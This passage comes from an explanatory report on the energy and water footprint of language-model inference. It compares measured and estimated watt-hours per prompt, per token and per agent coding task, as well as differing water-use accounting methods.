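Testing with a batch size of one matches how a person runs a model alone on their own machine. It also gives a rough ranking of models, but the ranking can change with larger batches. In Chkir and colleagues' tests with 1,800-token prompts, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini used 4.25 joules per token and Mistral 7B used 4.32 when each served one request. With eight requests in a batch, Phi-3 Mini used 1.44 joules per token and Mistral 7B only 0.76. Phi-3 Mini has a larger cache for each token of text, which reduces the energy it saves through batching. Batch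 size also mattered in the tests of 8-bit models, where 8-bit arithmetic appeared wasteful in small batches but saved energy in large ones.

Production-like tests are better for choosing a chip, a model or a batch size for a busy service. But they tend to understate the energy a real service uses, because they keep the batch full for the whole measurement. Google's figure more than doubled when the company counted the whole service. A real service's energy use is therefore likely to fall between the results of a batch-of-one test and a full-batch test, with a well-run large service much nearer the full-batch result.

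### Rereading a long history

The energy used to write each token after a long prompt matters more for agents than for chat, because agents work with long histories. Chkir and colleagues measured the energy per written token in four small models, excluding the energy used to read the prompt. Lengthening the prompt from 128 to 1,800 tokens raised it by 17 to 18 per cent in two models and 3 to 4 per cent in the other two.

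Chkir and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, the calculation that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Attention has several parallel parts, called heads. In the two models with the steeper rise, each head keeps its own keys and values. In the others, groups of heads share them, so the cache that stores them is smaller and takes less energy to read. One of these models, Mistral 7B, can also ignore text beyond a fixed distance, and Chkir and colleagues say this contributes too. But that distance is 4,096 tokens, longer than any text in their test, so it cannot have contributed.

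The results for the shared-key models also need some caution. Google's Gemma 2B used 2.33 joules per token in one experiment and 3.67 in another with the same prompt length and batch size, a gap far larger than the 4 per cent effect. Measurements for the two models with separate keys were more consistent.

Agents work with much longer texts than these. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of nearly a billion tokens, 94.8 per cent were earlier text that the model reused from its cache, and 0.4 per cent were newly written. Over a long session, the cached text reused in each call grew from 70,000 to 372,000 tokens.

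If the rise that Chkir and colleagues measured continued in a straight line, a token written after 70,000 tokens would take about 8 times as much energy as one written after a short prompt in a model with separate keys, and about 2.5 times as much in Gemma. These are rough estimates, because they extend the line some 40 times beyond the data. A straight line does have some support, since Vartziotis and colleagues timed three open models and found that the time to write a token grew almost linearly with the length of the context, even when the context came from the cache.

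Researchers still disagree about how much of an agent's energy goes on rereading. Vartziotis and colleagues used a formula to estimate that the engineer's work took about 250 kWh, with about 90 per cent of the computing energy spent on rereading. They had checked the formula only on 500-token prompts, and they place their figure towards the high end of the plausible range. A calculator that counts only the tokens the model writes gave 10 kWh for the same work.

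*Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) fitted an equation to GPU energy measured while agents fixed software bugs. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a B200, the equation gave 3.5 joules per token written, 0.034 joules per new token read and 0.002 joules per cached token. By those figures, cached text accounted for only about a tenth of a single agent's energy.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The energy for rereading depends on the length of the cache multiplied by the number of tokens written. Cho and colleagues' equation leaves out this product, so it counts much of the rereading energy as writing energy. Their agents also worked with shorter histories, usually under 64,000 tokens. At those lengths, rereading takes more than a tenth of the energy, but even in long sessions it probably takes less than 90 per cent.

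Deleting old text does not reliably save energy. Cho and colleagues tried keeping only the five most recent results from an agent's tools, on two agent systems and two models. Energy per task rose in all four cases, by 11 to 54 per cent, because the agents had to look up what they had lost. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task with a clean history would have cut the engineer's total by about 60 per cent, but they describe this as an upper limit for the same reason. Cho and colleagues also tested a helper agent that remembers its earlier searches and returns short references to code instead of copying it out, which cut GPU energy by 11 to 30 per cent with little change in the share of bugs fixed.

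### The energy of a whole agent task

Two 2026 studies measured agents running Qwen models of the same size on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Their results differ about 50-fold.

| | Cho and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One B200 | Two RTX PRO 6000s |
| Energy counted | GPU during model calls, minus idle power | Whole server for the whole task |
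| Tokens written per task | 15,400 | About 51,000 |
| Energy per task | 57 kJ (16 Wh) | 2,989 kJ (830 Wh) |

The agents in Luo and colleagues' test wrote more than three times as many tokens, which explains part of the gap. The rest comes from the hardware and the measurement boundary. The server averaged about 1,400 watts while serving one agent, including long pauses when the agent ran tests and the GPUs were almost idle.

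The same server used 63 times as much energy per token for the agent as it did when handling 16 chat requests a second, but it was reserved for that single agent. A provider would fill the agent's pauses with other customers' requests, so its energy per task would be much closer to the lower figure for the same amount of text. Neither 16 nor 830 Wh is a good estimate for a commercial coding agent, which shares its server and may use a far larger model.

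### Tokens, answers or completed tasks

Energy per token is the most common unit in bench tests. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes that the unit is attractive because it allows comparison across models, hardware and software, and converts easily into cost or carbon per token. Its inverse, tokens per watt, has become a business measure. Energy per token works well for comparing two chips or batch sizes on the same model and the same requests, but badly when the length of the answer changes.

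A longer answer can use more energy in total even though it uses less per token. In an invented example, a server uses 60 joules to read a prompt and 0.3 joules to write each token. An answer of 100 tokens takes 90 joules, or 0.9 joules per token. If the model pads the answer to 400 tokens, it takes 180 joules, or 0.45 joules per token.

Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, give a formula for this effect. With n for the tokens in the prompt, m for the tokens in the answer, and a to f for constants fitted to each model:

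energy per written token = a + b·n + c·m + (d + e·n + f·n²) ÷ m

The part divided by m is mostly the energy for reading the prompt, which a longer answer spreads over more tokens. The term c·m grows as the answer's cache gets longer. Energy per token therefore falls until the answer reaches a medium length, then rises. The measurements, on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, matched the formula to within about 2 per cent on average. The best combination of prompt and answer lengths used up to 33 times less energy per token than the worst.

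Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues suggest that operators could save energy by steering answers towards the most efficient length. This is a mistake when a short answer would be enough, because lengthening it lowers the energy per token but uses more electricity in total. Multiplying the formula by m gives the energy for the whole answer, and every term that contains m then grows as the answer gets longer.

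The unit can also exaggerate the effect of long prompts. Niu and colleagues found that energy per token roughly tripled for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters when prompts grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 5,000 and 10,000. Their figure divides all the energy by the number of tokens written, so it includes the energy used to read the longer prompts. Chkir and colleagues found much smaller rises, but they measured only the energy used for writing.

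Cho and colleagues' agents show the same problem in real measurements. These are their results for a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 35 billion parameters:

| System | Tokens processed per task | Tokens written per task | Energy per written token | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2.81 million | 16,800 | 0.61 J | 10.3 kJ |
| BOAD (several agents) | 3.93 million | 28,500 | 0.61 J | 17.5 kJ |
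| HyperAgent (several agents) | 2.47 million | 48,500 | 0.53 J | 25.6 kJ |

HyperAgent used the most energy per task because it wrote by far the most text, even though it processed the fewest tokens and used the least energy per written token.

Energy per answer avoids this problem and is suitable for comparing chat models on the same questions. But it doesn't measure whether the answers are good, so a model that gives a brief wrong answer looks efficient even if the user then has to ask twice more.

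Energy per completed task includes the energy spent on failed attempts. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small open model solved 18.8 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, and a failed attempt used about 3 Wh. If successful attempts used the same amount, each solved bug took about 16 Wh. In Cho and colleagues' tests of the 35-billion-parameter model, BOAD solved 69.8 per cent of the bugs and used 25 kJ per solved bug, while HyperAgent solved 66 per cent and used 39 kJ per solved bug.

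This is the best unit for agents, but it needs a clear test of success, which most chat lacks. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, reviewed 123 studies of energy-saving methods and found inconsistencies in how they evaluate the trade-offs between energy, speed and accuracy.

Energy use per solved task also depends on how hard the tasks are. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, HyperAgent used 175 kJ per solved bug on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench-Live, which draws on more recent bugs from a wider range of software, it solved only 23 per cent and used 793 kJ for each bug it solved.

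## Estimates for models whose makers publish nothing

Most of the widely used models come from companies that publish no energy figure, and outsiders can neither measure the servers' power use nor download the model. They can still find out which chips a company probably uses, how many tokens an answer contains, how fast the tokens arrive and what they cost. Researchers have based an estimation method on each of these. Every method also needs at least one number that only the provider knows, usually how many requests a server handles at once, and much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the different values researchers assume for it.

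### From 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh

The first well-known estimate started from the hardware. In 2023, in the journal Joule, Alex de Vries used a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, each with eight A100 GPUs. At 6.5 kW per server, they would use 564 MWh a day. Dividing that by 195 million requests a day gives 2.9 Wh per request, which many news stories reported as "3 Wh per prompt".

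Two assumptions pushed this figure up. De Vries assumed that every server drew its maximum power all day. SemiAnalysis had estimated the number of servers by assuming that each request had a 4,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer. An answer that long is about 1,500 words, far more than most people get from a chatbot.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) started from the computation instead. Its reference model was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. OpenAI has never published the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed 400 billion parameters with a quarter of them active for each token. The calculation then runs as follows:

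- 100 billion active parameters × 2 operations each × 500 tokens = 100 trillion operations
- at the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, this takes 0.1 seconds
- at 10 per cent of peak, a rough figure for chips serving a language model, it takes 1 second
- 1 second × 1,500 watts per GPU (with its share of the server and building) × 70 per cent = 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh

| | De Vries, 2023 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
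|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5, 175 billion parameters | GPT-4o, 100 billion active parameters |
| Prompt | 4,000 tokens | Short enough to ignore |
| Answer | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Power | Maximum | 70 per cent of maximum |
| Result | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

Epoch AI names answer length as the most important change. If energy rises in proportion to length, cutting 2,000 tokens to 500 accounts for a factor of four in the tenfold drop, and the smaller number of active parameters accounts for another 1.75. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 for the newer chip and everything else. Most of the fall in the estimate from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh therefore came from correcting assumptions about what people ask for, and a smaller part came from better efficiency.

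Even an assumption of 500 tokens per answer may be too high. Epoch AI cites a large set of chatbot conversations in which answers averaged 269 tokens, and its method gives about 0.16 Wh for an answer of that length. Other plausible assumptions give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

### How hard the chip works

Epoch AI's least certain input is its assumption that chips run at 10 per cent of their peak speed. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a guide for researchers who build AI for education, also assumes about 100 billion active parameters for a leading model, or 30 billion for a "fast" one. But it converts computation to energy at 2 trillion operations per joule, which is roughly what an H100 achieves at its 8-bit peak once the building's overhead is included. At that rate, Epoch AI's 100 trillion operations would take 50 joules, or 0.014 Wh, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.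 The guide's figure is far too low, because a chip running a language model spends most of its time waiting for memory and so never reaches its peak speed.

In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the guess by also counting memory traffic. They assign 0.52 picojoules to each operation and 11.68 picojoules to each bit that the H100 moves to or from memory, and add correction factors for wasted traffic. They estimate that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters uses 0.17 Wh of GPU energy for a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer.

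The equation from Vartziotis and colleagues gave results within 5 to 27 per cent of four measurements by Caravaca and his co-authors. However, they had set its correction factors using measurements from the same study, so the match shows that the equation can fit those models but doesn't test it on new ones. The equation also ignores mixture-of-experts designs, so it would overstate the energy of a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Anyone applying it to a closed model would face the same two unknowns as Epoch AI, the number of active parameters and the batch size.

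### Inferring energy from speed

A customer who pays for access to a closed model can time its answers. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) used such timings to estimate the energy use of 30 models. They calculated how long a request occupies a server from the delay before each answer began and the speed at which tokens then arrived. They assigned each model to a type of server and a number of GPUs. Where the company had not disclosed a model's size, they judged it from the speed. They assumed that the server was handling eight requests at once, and attributed an eighth of the power to each.

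For example, suppose a model on an eight-GPU H100 server takes 3.5 seconds to return 300 tokens. The server's GPUs can draw 5.6 kW and its other parts 4.6 kW. For a batch of eight, Jegham and colleagues assign each request about 6.5 per cent of the GPUs' maximum power and 6.25 per cent of the other parts', which comes to 0.65 kW. Over 3.5 seconds, the request uses 0.63 Wh, or 0.76 Wh with a PUE of 1.2.

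Their results for three lengths of exchange include:

| Model | 100-token prompt, 300-token answer | 1,000 and 1,000 | 10,000 and 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.21 Wh | 1.79 Wh |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 Wh | 1.42 Wh | 2.11 Wh |
| o3 (reasoning) | 7.0 Wh | 21.4 Wh | 39.2 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 23.8 Wh | 29.0 Wh | 33.6 Wh |

The assumed batch size is the weakest part of these estimates. Jegham and colleagues say that providers typically batch 4 to 16 requests. In their check on GPT-4o, going from four to eight cut the estimate by about 45 per cent, and going from eight to 16 cut it by another 43 per cent. But Chung and colleagues ran ordinary chat in batches of up to 512 on a single GPU. Outsiders cannot work out the batch size from response speed, because the customer sees the same speed whether the server is handling eight requests or 80, as long as the provider has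 enough chips.

Inferring a model's hardware from its speed can also produce errors. GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o, yet Jegham and colleagues estimated that it used 18 per cent more energy on the longest exchanges, which they attributed to older A100 chips. Epoch AI offers another possible explanation for its slowness: a provider can serve a model more cheaply by letting each user's tokens arrive more slowly. Larger batches have this effect. If OpenAI served GPT-4o mini this way, the method made an efficient service look wasteful.

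The speed method can be checked against measurements for the open models on the list. Jegham and colleagues used it to estimate that a 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 70B takes 1.10 Wh. Caravaca and his co-authors measured about 0.08 Wh for an answer of that length, or 0.14 Wh after applying Google's factor of 1.72 for the equipment around the chips. The speed method's estimate is therefore about eight times too high for this model, and by the same comparison about three times too high for Llama 3.1 405B. The method also gives 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same design and size as Llama 3.1 70B, so the more than fourfold difference between the two estimates can only come from how particular hosts ran the models or from the method itself.

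Krupp and colleagues estimated the energy use of a model on Mistral's servers by timing it there and on several set-ups of their own, then using the energy readings from the set-up with the closest timing. This was a pair of H200 GPUs handling one request at a time. A busy commercial service would almost certainly batch its requests, so its energy use is probably quite different. They acknowledge that testing more set-ups might produce a closer match.

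### What the price rules out

Unless a provider sells at a loss, the electricity for an answer costs less than the price of the answer, so dividing that price by the cost of electricity gives the simplest upper limit on the energy used. Early in 2025, according to Epoch AI, companies hosting Llama 3.1 405B charged an average of $3.50 per million tokens written, or 0.175 cents for a 500-token answer. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 22 Wh. This limit is too high to be very useful, because electricity is only a small part of the provider's costs.

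Including the rent of the chips gives a much tighter limit. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour and accounted for at most 1.5 kW, including its share of the server and building, so hosts used at most 0.75 kWh per dollar of rent. At that rate, the 500-token answer used at most 1.3 Wh. For the shorter exchange that Jegham and colleagues estimated at 1.99 Wh, the limit is about 1.05 Wh, even if hosts charged as much for reading tokens as for writing them. Either the hosts were losing money or, as the measurements suggest, the estimate was about twice too high.

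Epoch AI used the same prices to support its assumption that chips run at 10 per cent of peak. At the H100's 8-bit peak, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost 22 cents in rent. Hosts charged 16 times that, so if margins were thin, the chips were running at roughly 6 per cent of peak. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10 per cent, which lowers the energy estimate, but applied it to the 16-bit peak, which is half as high and raises the estimate. The two effects nearly cancel, and using 6 per cent of the 8-bit peak throughout would give between 0.2 and 0.25 Wh for GPT-4o.

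Price is most useful for estimating the energy use of open models, because any company can host them and competition keeps margins low. For GPT-4o, a price of $10 per million tokens written implied an upper limit of 3.75 Wh for a 500-token answer, which rules out neither 3 Wh nor 0.3 Wh. The limit is also invalid if a company charges less than its costs, as it may when spending investors' money to win customers. Prices don't reliably rank a company's models by energy use either, since it may take a larger margin on some than on others.

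### The claim of 40 Wh for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Guardian reported that a medium-length answer of about 1,000 tokens could use up to 40 Wh, and technology sites repeated the figure. It came from the University of Rhode Island's AI lab, which produced *How Hungry is AI?* and keeps an online dashboard of its estimates. 3DTested's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* warned beneath its headline that the hardware and usage assumptions might be inaccurate, but many later reports left out this caveat.

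The 40 Wh figure was the top of a range. The lab's average for GPT-5 was 18.35 Wh, compared with 2.12 Wh for GPT-4, according to Chang in the trade newspaper Digitimes. The claim that GPT-5 uses 8.6 times as much electricity comes from that comparison. But the lab's paper had estimated that GPT-4 used 6.5 Wh for a 1,000-token answer, and GPT-5 would use only 2.8 times that much.

The method calculates energy from response time. On the H100 server in the example above, 40 Wh corresponds to about three minutes of answering, and 18.35 Wh to about 84 seconds. GPT-5 could take that long when it reasoned at length. But the method also assumes that each request uses an eighth of the server for the whole time, which is doubtful. If the saving from each doubling of the batch continued up to 64 requests, the 40 Wh estimate would fall to about 7 Wh and the 18.35 Wh average to about 3.4 Wh.

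Token counts provide a second check on the 40 Wh figure. Oviedo and colleagues convert a measurement of DeepSeek-R1 by Chung and colleagues to 20.9 Wh per answer on H100s, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Multiplying by 1.72 to include other equipment gives about 3.2 Wh per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, GPT-5 would have to write more than 12,000 tokens to use 40 Wh on a 1,000-token answer. GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million tokens written, including hidden reasoning, also implies that a 40 Wh answer would involve at least 5,300 billed tokens.

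A figure of 40 Wh is possible for a hard problem that takes thousands of tokens of reasoning, but very unlikely for an ordinary question. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, told reporters that GPT-5's thinking mode could use five to ten times as much energy as a standard response. If a standard response uses Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, that would be 1.7 to 3.4 Wh.

Epoch AI also published a figure of about 40 Wh, which readers can easily confuse with this one. It is an estimate for GPT-4o processing a 100,000-token document, assuming OpenAI had done nothing to limit how computation grows with prompt length. The equation that Krupp and colleagues fitted to measurements gives 5.9 Wh for a prompt twice as long, but that is for a smaller model and counts only the GPUs' energy.

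### Microsoft's simulation

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft released their simulation as a preprint in 2025, and Oviedo and colleagues published the final version in Joule in 2026. They avoid guessing the batch size by starting from the throughput of a whole server, the total number of tokens it writes per second for all its users:

energy per answer (Wh) = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × server power (kW) × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second

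At 70 per cent of its 10.2 kW maximum, a server with eight H100s draws 7.14 kW. If it writes 2,300 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds of server time and uses 0.93 kJ. A PUE of 1.2 raises this to 1.12 kJ, or 0.31 Wh at 3.6 kJ per watt-hour.

Oviedo and colleagues took speeds from Nvidia's published benchmarks of open models and drew 10,000 combinations of answer length, power and PUE. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, which they treat as stand-ins for leading commercial models, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When the typical answer grew from 300 to 5,000 tokens, as with reasoning models, the median rose to 3.91 Wh.

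The simulation gives 0.73 GWh a day for a billion ordinary prompts, including the factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. If a tenth of the prompts need long answers, the total rises to about 1.7 GWh, and the long answers would then use about 60 per cent of the electricity. Oviedo and colleagues chose a tenth because at that share long answers account for roughly half of all tokens, in line with usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

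They call the load manageable, estimating that even 10 billion prompts a day would use only 1.2 TWh a year. But that figure uses their improved-efficiency case and includes no long answers. Their mixed case, without the improvements, would use about 6.2 TWh a year.

Anyone can apply the formula to newer hardware once somebody has measured its throughput. *Per-query energy consumption of LLMs*, published on the Muxup blog in January 2026, uses results from InferenceMAX, an open benchmark of current chips. It notes that the benchmark's speeds are impossible without batching and that the set-up for one AMD chip is specialised for every feasible batch size, so the results describe a finely tuned server. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the benchmark, now called InferenceX, includes the facility's overhead in its figures for provisioned power but not in its measured figures. Users should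 therefore check the label before comparing them.

### Were earlier figures 4 to 20 times too high?

Oviedo and colleagues calculated the 4- to 20-fold overstatement by comparing their medians with de Vries's estimate, a test by AI Energy Score and two estimates by the International Energy Agency (IEA). They first adjusted the AI Energy Score and IEA figures to 8-bit arithmetic.

| Earlier figure | Wh | Microsoft's median | Ratio |
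|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, ChatGPT | 2.9 | 0.31 | 9 |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
| IEA, Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |
| IEA, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 4 |

Independent measurements with large batches support this direction. Counting only the GPUs, they put Llama 3.1 70B at 0.04 to 0.05 Wh after the same adjustment, below Microsoft's 0.09 Wh and far below 1 Wh. By this standard, Jegham and colleagues' figures for the Llama models are also 5 to 12 times too high, although Microsoft's comparison includes only their estimate for GPT-4o, which fits.

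The size of the correction is less certain. Microsoft's medians leave out the allowance of 1.31, and including it would cut the range to roughly 3 to 15. The comparison also rests on only four figures, and Microsoft says none of them accounted for batching. This study therefore doesn't justify dividing any published figure by ten.

The simulation's assumptions mostly lower its energy estimates, especially for long answers. Its benchmarks come from fully loaded servers and cover answers of up to about 4,000 tokens. For longer answers, Oviedo and colleagues held the speed constant. Nvidia's results show that speed falls even within the benchmarked range, with Llama 3.1 405B dropping from 4,572 tokens a second for 2,048-token answers to 2,911 for answers twice as long. If speed fell further for longer answers, the 3.91 Wh estimate would rise. In one check, Oviedo and colleagues let power rise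 with throughput, as it does on real servers, and the median for long answers increased by 20 per cent.

Long prompts matter even more. The main simulation fixes the prompt at 500 tokens. In the same Nvidia data, the Llama model wrote 2,000-token answers at 3,662 tokens a second after 500-token prompts, but at only 370 after 20,000-token prompts. By Microsoft's formula, an answer to the longer prompt takes about ten times as much energy. Caching would save part of the extra energy when the model has already read the text. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they also exclude tool calls and the management of long histories.

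All eight authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and has an interest in low figures. They used open models and published benchmarks, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic, which holds up for short answers. Microsoft's interest more likely affected the framing, such as the choice to lead with "overstated" and to use the improved case to illustrate a global load.

### The projected savings

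Oviedo and colleagues expect improvements already in use or close to it to cut energy per answer by a factor of 8 to 20. They tested three kinds of improvement separately on the 0.31 Wh median. Better hardware and buildings lowered it to 0.16 Wh, better serving software to 0.11 Wh, and better models to 0.08 Wh. The range of 8 to 20 comes from multiplying moderate gains from all three. The gains are 1.5 for hardware, 2 for serving and 2.5 to 3 for models at the lower end, and 2, 2.5 and 4 at the upper end.

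Multiplying the gains works only if they are separate, and some overlap. Storing numbers in fewer bits, for instance, is counted as a gain for models but depends on newer chips that support it. The largest gains come from sending prompts to smaller models and writing fewer tokens, so they depend on the smaller model's answer being good enough. Mytton adds two more conditions, that providers deploy the improvements and that cheaper tokens do not lead to many more of them.

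The baseline is a 2025 model on H100s, and providers have since moved much of their work to newer chips and begun routing prompts between models. Dividing a recent measurement by 8 or 20 would therefore count some of the savings twice.

### Why so many estimates land near 0.3 Wh

For short chats, the estimates from Epoch AI (0.3 Wh), Microsoft (0.31 Wh) and Jegham and colleagues (0.42 Wh) are close to the figures from Google and Altman. The median that Garland and Heneghan simulated is also close, although their designs draw on much newer open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

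These results are less independent than they appear. Garland and Heneghan took their power level, their range of PUE and their allowance for spare capacity from Oviedo and colleagues. Epoch AI, like Oviedo and colleagues, took the 70 per cent power level from a study by Microsoft researchers. The estimates also assume different answer lengths. Epoch AI's is for 500 tokens, and its method would give about 0.17 Wh for 300, the length of Microsoft's typical answer. Jegham and colleagues' estimate is close to the others even though their batch size looks far too small, so some other error probably offsets it.

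Garland and Heneghan provide the best evidence that such models are roughly right. They set one constant using six of Nvidia's published speed tests, then predicted 13 others, 12 of them to within a factor of two. That is precise enough to support an estimate of a few tenths of a watt-hour for a short answer, but not to choose between 0.25 and 0.4 watt-hours.

These figures don't apply to agents, because they all describe a short prompt and an answer of a few hundred tokens. In Garland and Heneghan's scenario for a university that uses AI heavily in 2030, ordinary conversation uses about 20 per cent of the electricity and agents about 78 per cent. Multiplying the number of model calls, including the hidden ones, by the median energy of a request gives only 14.5 per cent of the total. Using the mean gives 39 per cent, because agents' calls contain far more text than the requests behind the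 average.

The outside methods also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Computation per token depends on the amount of cached text, which the formulas above mostly leave out, and timing an agent counts pauses while its tools run as well as the model's work. Price is more reliable for long tasks because the provider bills for every call. At no more than 0.75 kWh per dollar, a coding session billed at $4 would use at most 3 kWh, provided that the price covers the rent of the chips. This limit is loose, but it covers the whole session, and a user can calculate it from the bill.

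## Water: why published figures differ more than a hundredfold

Data centres meter water for whole buildings, so researchers estimate the water used for one answer by multiplying its estimated energy use by the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour. Their figures differ because they disagree about both the energy used and which water to count. Google gives 0.26 millilitres (mL) for a text prompt, Mistral gives 45 mL for a 400-token answer, and newspapers have repeated a figure of 519 mL for a short email.

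### Withdrawal, consumption and WUE

A power plant on a river may take in a large volume of water to cool its steam and return nearly all of it. Withdrawal counts all the water the plant takes in, while consumption counts only the water that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) puts withdrawal at 43.8 litres and consumption at 3.1 litres for the average kilowatt-hour generated in the United States, so confusing the two can change a claim 14-fold.

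AI uses water in data centres, power plants and chip factories. Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, and many data centres remove it with cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water passing through them. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators drain the remaining water after three to ten passes and top up with clean water, often drinking water. Power plants consume water to generate the electricity. Chip factories need ultrapure water, but few publish figures. Li and colleagues therefore leave manufacturing out of their estimates, although Apple attributes 99 per cent of its water footprint to its supply chain.

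Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the industry's measure of on-site water use, in litres for each kilowatt-hour delivered to the computers. An operator can calculate it from the water it withdraws or the water it consumes. Google's WUE for 2024 was 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, based on consumption. The company consumes about 80 per cent of what it withdraws, so the figure based on withdrawal would be about 1.44. Fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure WUE, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026).

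### Google's five drops

Elsworth and colleagues started from the 0.24 Wh that the median Gemini prompt used in May 2025. They subtracted the building's overhead, because WUE counts only the electricity that reaches the computers, and multiplied the rest by Google's WUE. One litre per kilowatt-hour is the same as one millilitre per watt-hour, so:

(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 mL per Wh = 0.25 mL

Google reports 0.26 mL, or about five drops, because it worked from unrounded values. The figure covers only the water that Google's data centres consume.

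Generating that 0.24 Wh also consumed water, and the amount depends on the grid. Li and colleagues use a US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour and cite a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that puts it at 4.35. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses a world average that works out at about 9.9.

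| Source of the electricity | Litres per kWh | Power-plant water | Total with Google's cooling water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Li and colleagues) | 1.29 | 0.31 mL | 0.57 mL |
| US average (Li and colleagues) | 3.14 | 0.75 mL | 1.0 mL |
| US average (Lawrence Berkeley) | 4.35 | 1.04 mL | 1.3 mL |
| Washington State (Li and colleagues) | 9.50 | 2.28 mL | 2.5 mL |
| World average (Aczel and colleagues) | 9.9 | 2.4 mL | 2.6 mL |

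Much of the variation comes from hydropower. The usual method counts the water that evaporates from a dam's reservoir as water used to produce the dam's electricity, which is why Washington State, with its many dams, has such a high figure. Estimates that include reservoirs also differ. For Sweden, Li and colleagues use 6 litres per kilowatt-hour, while the United Nations report gives about 21.

Andy Masley, an independent researcher who has checked many claims about AI and water, objects in *I might have found the specific way* that a reservoir loses the same water whether or not a data centre draws power from its dam. He estimates that reservoirs account for about half of the US average. He is right about the effect of one more prompt, since running the turbines a little harder does not make the lake evaporate faster. Without reservoirs, the US total for Google's prompt would be about 0.6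 mL. There is more reason to include reservoirs when calculating a grid's yearly water use.

Elsworth and colleagues included only equipment under Google's operational control, where the company can make changes. They measured water consumption rather than withdrawal because evaporated water is no longer available to other local users. Google decides how to cool each site, and it has committed to using air cooling in normal operation at new data centres in places with high water stress.

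Critics want the figures to include water used by power plants. Calma's article in The Verge, *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, quotes Alex de Vries-Gao as saying that Google's figure shows only "the tip of the iceberg". The International Energy Agency attributes 60 per cent of data centres' water consumption to indirect sources such as power plants, according to PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'*. For Google's prompt, the indirect share is about 75 per cent at the US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour.

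Companies' lack of control over power plants is a weak reason for leaving out the water those plants consume, because Elsworth and colleagues do count the carbon dioxide from the same plants. Leaving out the water also gives companies an incentive to move their water use from data centres to power plants. A data centre that switches to air cooling reports almost no water use, even though it needs more electricity and the power plants supplying it consume more water.

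Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors, also objected to Google's claim that its figure is orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of up to 50 mL, because those estimates include water used by power plants. The on-site part of his group's US average is 2.2 mL, about eight times Google's figure, whereas 50 mL is nearly 200 times. Ren also criticised Google for comparing a median with averages. If Google's mean were 2.7 times its median, as in Garland and Heneghan's simulation, the average prompt would use about 0.7 mL on site and 2.7 mL in total at the US average for power-plant water. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, complained that The Verge's headline would reinforce the belief that chatbots add much to a person's water footprint. The critics are right about power-plant water, but including it still leaves a typical chat prompt at no more than a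 few millilitres.

### Where the other figures come from

**Li and colleagues: 500 mL for 10 to 50 answers.** This estimate is for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, reading a prompt of up to 800 words and writing 150 to 300. Li and colleagues assumed 4 Wh of server energy, which they took from OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages. Their formula is:

water = server energy × (WUE + PUE × power-plant litres per kWh)

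With Microsoft's US averages, this gives 4 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14), or 16.9 mL, so about 30 answers use 500 mL. The range of 10 to 50 answers comes from differences in data centre location, not in the kind of question. The same answer uses 47.5 mL in Washington State and 7.1 mL in Ireland.

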